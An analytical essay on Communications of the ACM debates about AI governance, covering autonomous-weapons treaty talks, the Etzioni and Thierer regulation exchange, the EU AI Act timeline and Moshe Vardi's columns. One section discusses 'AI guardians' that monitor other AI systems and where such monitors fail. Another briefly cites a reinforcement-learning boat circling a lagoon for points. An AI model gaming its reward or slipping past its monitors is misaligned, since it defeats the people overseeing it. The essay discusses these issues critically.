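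Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the draft came to use that verb. At about two in the morning, it still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both, and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, also reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

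Supporters could seek a treaty outside the convention. A UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. As Wallach noted, the same convention failed to ban land mines in the 1990s, and a separate process then produced a treaty that 162 countries have joined. The United States, Russia and China did not join. If a treaty on autonomous weapons were made the same way, its effect on countries that don't sign would depend on whether Goose is right that stigma restrains them too.

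### Etzioni against O'Sullivan and Thierer

Three years after the weapons debate, in December 2018, the magazine ran another Point/Counterpoint, this time on regulating AI in general. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote the Point. Etzioni (2018), in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, proposed leaving research alone and regulating applications in areas such as transport and medicine. Research was going on in every country and would continue whatever Washington did, he argued, and nobody could define AI well enough to regulate it as a whole. He offered five guidelines:

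1. Don't weaponize AI.
2. An AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, so "the AI did it" is no excuse.
3. An AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human.
4. It must not keep or disclose confidential information without prior approval from the source.
5. It must not increase any bias that already exists.

Etzioni proposed that existing agencies apply these rules, because he thought a single new AI regulator would probably be unworkable. If a driverless car crashes, its owner is responsible at first, and the manufacturer shares the blame if a defect contributed. This approach is sensible for cars, where courts have a century of experience, but it works less well for the first guideline, since none of the agencies he named, including the Federal Trade Commission, can tell the Pentagon what to build. The fifth guideline relies on mathematical methods to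 keep out extra bias, so it is subject to the conflict between definitions of fairness.

Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer (2018), in *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, defended permissionless innovation. Thierer, O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell (2017) had set out the principle in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, writing that innovation should continue unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems later, if they appear. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, would restrict a technology until its makers had shown it to be safe. O'Sullivan and Thierer feared that this would deprive people of life-saving inventions.

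Thierer still wanted some governance, mainly through "soft law" such as voluntary standards and codes of conduct. In Technology Liberation Front's *Debating the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that a new robotics commission would mostly help incumbents. He recalled a 1990s magazine poster of four powerful online services, including America Online and Prodigy, and thought those firms would have used a Federal Computer Commission, had one existed, to keep out newcomers. Regulators do get captured, but the example is awkward for his argument because online services reached their customers over telephone lines that federal rules required phone companies to open to them.

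Thierer also noted that the two sides agreed on a lot. Neither wanted rules for AI "at the general-purpose level," and both preferred to look at particular applications. This approach made sense in 2018, when most AI products did one job.

Etzioni's approach makes less sense for a large language model. Suppose a company releases one without knowing how people will use it. A bank uses it to screen loan applications, a clinic uses it to summarize medical records, and a criminal uses it to write malware. Etzioni's rules cover the bank and the clinic fairly well, since both already have regulators. They also make the criminal liable, provided the police can identify him. But if one flaw in the model affects ten thousand businesses, each agency sees only the effects on the businesses it regulates, and the company that could fix the flaw may count as doing research.

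Under permissionless innovation, a company releases its model and everyone waits to see whether it causes harm. That is reasonable for loan decisions, where harm would build up gradually and courts could compensate applicants, but it is a poor plan if the model can help somebody make a pathogen. O'Sullivan and Thierer would allow an exception when there is a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. Before release, however, only the company has the model, so only the company could make that case, and it has a strong incentive not to. The exception is useless unless outsiders can test the model before release or the company has to report its own tests.

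Jeremy Howard opposed rules for models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat, and that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies with access to the raw models. He is right about guarantees, but a regulator can apply a narrower test that the 2018 debate lacked and ask only whether a model gives a beginner real help with a pathogen.

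### Red flags and guardians

Etzioni's third guideline resembles a proposal that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made in the magazine in July 2016. Walsh called it the Turing Red Flag law, after Alan Turing and an 1865 British law that required someone to walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. Designers would have to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and each system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. A driverless car might have special plates or a flashing magenta light. A poker bot would have to announce itself, and Siri could no longer reply "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status" when asked whether it was a computer.

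Walsh admitted that some pretense is useful, such as in interactive fiction, and that the original red flag law restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways. The main objection to requiring disclosure is that only honest companies will comply. Disclosure also does little to prevent emotional attachment. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew Eliza was a program when she asked to be left alone with it.

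Legislators adopted the idea anyway. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act is broader and requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Neither law includes Walsh's rule about one machine identifying itself to another, which could become important as people use AI agents to shop.

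Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, called for AI "guardians" that would supervise other AI systems. The article was a father-and-son project, as UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016) noted. The Etzionis reasoned that systems which keep learning after release may depart from their programmers' guidelines, and that no human can follow the changes in real time. For example, a driverless car might detect that other cars speed and start speeding too. A guardian monitoring the car would keep it to the speed limit.

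Other guardians would investigate a series of drone crashes, audit a hospital's treatment software or warn a military contractor about weak cyber defenses. An "ethics bot" would infer a person's values from past behavior and apply them, perhaps by investing the person's savings in green companies. This approach seems doubtful because people often act in ways they don't approve of. For example, the bot would infer from a smoker's behavior that the smoker approves of smoking.

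An obvious objection is that the guardians would themselves need oversight. The Etzionis answered that humans should keep the final say and an off switch, but they had just argued that humans can't keep up. In Issues in Science and Technology, they suggested a third layer of overseers and conceded that they knew of no way to build a perfect system. Their idea works when the guardian has a simple check to make. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which can be much simpler than the wiring it protects because it only has to measure current. A speed monitor is nearly as simple. But they also wanted a guardian to stop an attack if a child ran into the target area. That guardian would have to recognize children, and if it learned from the same data as the weapon, it may miss the same ones.

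Even so, this is close to the safeguard Østvold wanted, and AI companies now routinely use one model to screen another's output. *Eyes on AI*, a reply to the Etzionis published in Issues in Science and Technology, called for more conventional governance through standards, testing and oversight, and legislators have mostly taken that approach. The EU AI Act requires systems in high-risk uses such as hiring to keep automatic logs and allow a person to oversee and stop them, but it doesn't require an AI overseer.

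### The EU AI Act

The magazine addressed the Act directly in December 2024 with *The EU AI Act and the Wager on Trustworthy AI*, by Alejandro Bellogín and five co-authors. They argued that no single group can easily assess AI's impact, so policymakers should seek advice from interdisciplinary groups on ethics, responsibility and transparency. This proposal is milder than anything in the 2018 debate. It covers who should advise regulators but not how to tell whether the rules are working.

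The Act sets its strictest duties by application, as Etzioni proposed, and largely exempts research. It departs from both sides of the 2018 debate by also regulating general-purpose models. Their makers must document them and test the most powerful ones for serious risks. The Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for military use, so it has no counterpart to Etzioni's first guideline.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, as the National Law Review reported that month.

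| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on "nudification" apps |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as elevators |

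The rules for high-risk uses, the part of the Act nearest to what Etzioni wanted, will therefore start nine years after his article.

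## Moshe Vardi's columns on jobs, ethics and the power of technology companies

Moshe Vardi, who doubted both sides of the weapons debate, edited the magazine from 2008 to 2017 and has since been a senior editor and regular columnist. He is a professor at Rice University and has worked for almost fifty years on automated reasoning, the attempt to make machines draw logical conclusions.

One of his early columns on machine intelligence dealt with the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince a judge in a typed conversation that it is human. In June 2014 a chatbot posing as a teenage boy fooled a third of the judges in one such contest, and that September Vardi asked whether Turing himself would have passed. He later told Communications of the ACM that Turing's 1950 paper was "incredibly prophetic" about the possibility of machine intelligence but ignored the consequences. In *A Paradigm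 Shift in Computer Science?*, a set of slides for a talk, Vardi declared that AI was at "peak hype," but unlike Bundy, he didn't conclude that people could relax.

### The duty to build driverless cars

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Vardi wrote in Communications of the ACM that the victory had removed an old obstacle to automation. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell. A good driver can't write down everything she does, so a programmer can't turn it into rules. In 2004 economists cited this as a reason driving was unlikely to be automated soon, and a year later a Stanford car drove itself over 100 miles of desert trail. AlphaGo had developed its "intuition" by playing against itself, so nobody had to put it into words.

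Vardi expected engineers to solve the technical problems of automated driving "in the coming decade." He wrote that about 1.25 million people die in car accidents every year and that human error causes over 90% of the accidents. These figures fit his claim that automation could save over a million lives a year. But close to 10% of American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and he expected most of them to disappear. He cited manufacturing as a precedent, where output was at a record high while employment was lower than in 1947.

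Vardi decided that saving lives must come first, so computing professionals have "a moral imperative" to develop and deploy automated driving. He argued that they also have a duty to acknowledge the harm to workers and to work with social scientists on it, because the solution to the labor problem will be political.

The figure of a million lives is right only if driverless cars avoid every crash a person would have caused and cause none of their own. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, examined more than 5,000 crashes. It estimated that automated cars would prevent only about a third of them if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk or tired. To prevent most of the rest, the cars would have to put safety ahead of a passenger's wish to go faster, the problem Dietterich and Horvitz described in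 their example of a trip to the airport.

In the same column where he weighed lives against jobs, Vardi suggested that automation might explain rising death rates among white middle-aged Americans, which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton had linked to suicide and substance abuse. If so, job losses also cause deaths, which complicates his comparison. These deaths are probably fewer than the million a year on the roads, but Vardi gave no estimate of them.

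His decade ended in May 2026, and he was about half right. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling rides in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Waymo's researchers reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. But the cars operate in areas the company has mapped and tested, which is easier than driving anywhere a person can. More than nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, most of which have no driverless cars.

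The driving jobs are mostly still there. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States in 2016 and about 2.2 million in 2024. Vardi gave no date for the losses, so they may still come, but his 10% figure was always a poor guide to their size. In 2017 the US Commerce Department counted 15.5 million workers whose jobs involved significant driving, and only 3.8 million of them were mainly drivers. Self-driving vehicles would not replace workers such as plumbers, who may drive to every job but are needed there for other work.

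Vardi's career offers another reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment. In the early 2000s, when American programmers feared losing their jobs to India, he helped lead an ACM study that concluded they need not worry. He says the next twenty years proved it right. The best counterargument is that offshoring moved work from some people to others, while a machine that can do anything a person can do could take the new jobs as well as the old.

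Vardi thinks this has started to happen to programmers. In the July 2026 Communications of the ACM, he wrote that AI coding tools were making senior developers more productive while entry-level jobs disappeared. He cited American job postings for software developers, which peaked around mid-2022. ChatGPT came out later, so something else, probably the end of the pandemic hiring boom, must have started the decline. His stronger point is that people become senior developers by first being junior ones, so a company that stops hiring beginners is relying on somebody else to train its future experts.

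### Law, ethics and working for Big Tech

In 2016 Vardi treated the job losses as a problem for politics to solve, and at first he took the same view of misconduct by technology companies. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. Commentators declared an ethics crisis in computer science, and universities rushed to add ethics courses.

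Vardi (2019), in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, argued that computing had a public policy crisis rather than an ethical one. He compared it with the arrival of the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908 and brought mass motoring and its crashes. Safer cars and roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws have since reduced the fatality rate, while ethics training for drivers contributed little. He thought the same applied to "surveillance capitalism," the business of collecting personal data to sell targeted advertising. Because it was profitable and, in many countries, legal, he thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give it up over ethical qualms.

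A footnote cited the previous month's debate on AI regulation, in which O'Sullivan and Thierer had worried about lost innovation. Vardi replied that "the whole point of regulation is to chill certain kinds of innovation."

Vardi was right that the companies wouldn't reform themselves, but the Model T is a weak comparison. Programmers are more like the people who design cars than the people who drive them, and designers can evade a law. Trim recalled in *Computing's Social Obligation* that Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests. The regulation failed for years because people at the company were willing to get around it.

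In August 2019 the magazine published a case for teaching ethics, *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant, Vredenburgh and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Harvard program that puts ethics into ordinary computer science courses. Grosz and her colleagues had noticed that even students who cared about ethics forgot it once absorbed in a technical design. A separate ethics course does little about that, so a philosopher, usually an advanced doctoral student, joins a technical course for one or two class meetings and sets an assignment.

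In the machine learning course, for example, students looked at an employer whose hiring results correlated with race even though its procedure had a sound business reason. They discussed whether this was discrimination, then designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices. In the programming languages course, students had been learning to prove that a program meets its specification, and they considered what an ethical specification would look like.

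The pilot covered 14 courses over three semesters. In every course, more than 80% of the students who answered a survey found the sessions interesting, and in all but two courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later courses. Professors typically spent about three hours per course on the sessions. The survey is good evidence that students like the sessions, but it didn't measure what they do at work years later. Grosz and her colleagues didn't expect any single session to produce ethical designers, but they hoped that repetition would build a habit.

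Trim welcomed the program but thought classical ethics was not enough. The magazine had put Socrates on its cover, and Trim pointed out that women in ancient Athens had no rights and slavery was legal. Trim argued that computer scientists would have to listen to people unlike themselves who live with the systems' effects.

Vardi moved some way toward the ethicists. He helped design a course at Rice in which students write an essay on their own social responsibility instead of taking a final exam. His March 2022 column, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, called surveillance capitalism unethical, although three years earlier he had thought such criticism "misguided." He recalled that Timnit Gebru, who had proposed datasheets for datasets, left Google in 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. An ACM conference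 on fairness then suspended Google's sponsorship, but Vardi had seen almost no serious discussion elsewhere in the organization of ACM's ties to such companies. Google funds the Turing Award's $1 million prize.

ACM now requires people who nominate or endorse award candidates to attest that, as far as they know, the candidate has not violated its Code of Ethics. Vardi asked how this applies to the leaders of companies with an unethical business model, but didn't propose an answer. He was also too quick to write that it would be "extremely difficult" to argue that surveillance capitalism supports the public good. Advertising pays for search, maps and email for billions of people, many of whom could not afford a subscription. A defender could cite the Code's concern for the least advantaged, though that would not excuse every use of users' data.

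A January 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM* told the profession in its title "You Have Blood on Your Hands!", mainly because of social media. In January 2025, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi took back half of the 2019 argument. He still wanted laws, but he now believed there was also an ethics crisis. He asked whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech and answered "It depends", though he wrote that most people would agree it is unethical to work for Big Tobacco.

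Vardi's example was Uber under Travis Kalanick, which skirted regulations and dismissed safety problems while many employees who knew about it stayed. He concluded that Big Tech workers mostly don't ask themselves hard questions.

Some employees clearly do good by staying at large technology companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The protest worked because the signers had jobs at Google. Vardi's Uber example also supports staying, at least for some people, because a whistleblower exposed the company by leaking more than 124,000 of its files. The comparison with tobacco doesn't help much, since a cigarette company has one main product and Google has hundreds. A spam filter and a system for profiling teenagers raise different ethical questions, even if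 the same company pays for both.

The hardest objection, in the 2019 column, is that a company will replace an engineer who resigns over a legal and very profitable business model. Employees acting together are harder to replace, and the November 2025 Communications of the ACM included an article urging tech workers to organize.

In *Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!*, Vardi asked the chief executives of technology companies to defend university research when the American government was considering deep cuts to the National Science Foundation's budget in 2025. As evidence of the research's value, he noted that 870 of the 1,883 people who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2023 went into industry, but he did not discuss whether any of them should have refused those jobs.

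### A field in crisis

Vardi's July 2024 column in Communications of the ACM began with a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published that January. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Vardi drew attention to their other worries, including false information, authoritarian control and inequality. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should progress faster or slower, but broadly agreed that research on reducing its risks deserved higher priority. Only about 15% of those contacted responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so, so the survey is better evidence that such worries are common than of the exact percentages.

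Vardi then searched for the word "risk" in the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. He found it only in a warning that submissions breaking the rules "risk being removed without consideration." The search was a poor measure of the conference's attention to risk, because the same call listed safety among its topics. Vardi conceded that NeurIPS has a code of ethics and may send papers for ethics review.

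Vardi's more serious argument was that no one could act for the whole field. ACM's special interest group on AI doesn't sponsor the major AI conferences, and separate organizations run AAAI's conference, its international counterpart and NeurIPS. University and company researchers also have different incentives. He thought the problem, like climate change, needs collective action, so he wanted a professional society to act as "convenor and moderator" of a conversation across the whole field. He hoped someone would take over from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which dissolved in 2013. Norberto Patrignani, a former member who teaches computer ethics in Turin, replied that he was ready to help.

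Vardi (2025) described a different crisis in the sequel, *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*. He was concerned with shrinking federal research funding, falling numbers of international students and worse job prospects for graduates, while companies spent heavily on AI. He published *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism* in January 2026 and returned to the crisis in his July column, describing a meeting with 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had chosen the wrong field. He wrote that students' use of AI had made homework obsolete and that coding "may not be a viable skill at all."

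The first ACM AI Leadership Summit, scheduled for Atlanta from August 30 to September 2, 2026, was the closest response to his 2024 call. Elisa Bertino, who became ACM's president that summer, chaired the organizing committee, according to Knowledgespeak's *ACM announces AI Leadership Summit in Atlanta, August 2026*. The guest list included researchers, companies and policymakers, and ACM's *Program at a Glance* listed a discussion of safety and control in AI agents.

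ACM did not present the summit as a response to Vardi, and a four-day event is a small part of what he wanted. In July, after the summit was announced, he was still asking ACM for "a deep conversation" about the future of computing, modeled on the offshoring study of 2005–2006. That study had a defined question and ended in a published report, so it is a better model than a conference. ACM may still find it hard to lead such an effort. Computational Complexity pointed out in reply that the Computing Research Association already takes the lead on research and brings department heads together.

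### Lost work or extinction

Vardi signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira pressed him for a number. Vardi put the chance of extinction by 2050 below 1%, while warning that such figures come "out of thin air." Shapira put it at 50%. Vardi put the chance that people will be "screwed" at about 50%, by which he meant mainly mass unemployment among office workers, with the kind of political resentment that followed the loss of factory jobs. He also feared that people who let machines think for them would forget how to think.

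Vardi said he signed because he wanted society to have some control over a technology that companies develop for profit, with no regulation or liability. His case shows that a signature is weak evidence of how large the signer thinks the risk is.

One of Vardi's two main reasons for his low number was that AI systems have no desires of their own. This is a weak defense, because a program can pursue a goal without wanting anything, as OpenAI's boat did when it circled the lagoon for points. Vardi changed his emphasis during the conversation and said he was more worried about people using AI as a means, for example by putting it in charge of nuclear forces. Bundy had made the same exception in 2017.

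The other reason was that people would build safeguards. Shapira asked him to imagine a data center that had the abilities of millions of geniuses and obeyed any command, and asked whether it could kill everyone if told to. Vardi replied that nobody would build one without safeguards. He pointed to nuclear missiles, which two people must act together to launch. But governments control those missiles, and Vardi had just said that the companies building AI were under no such control.
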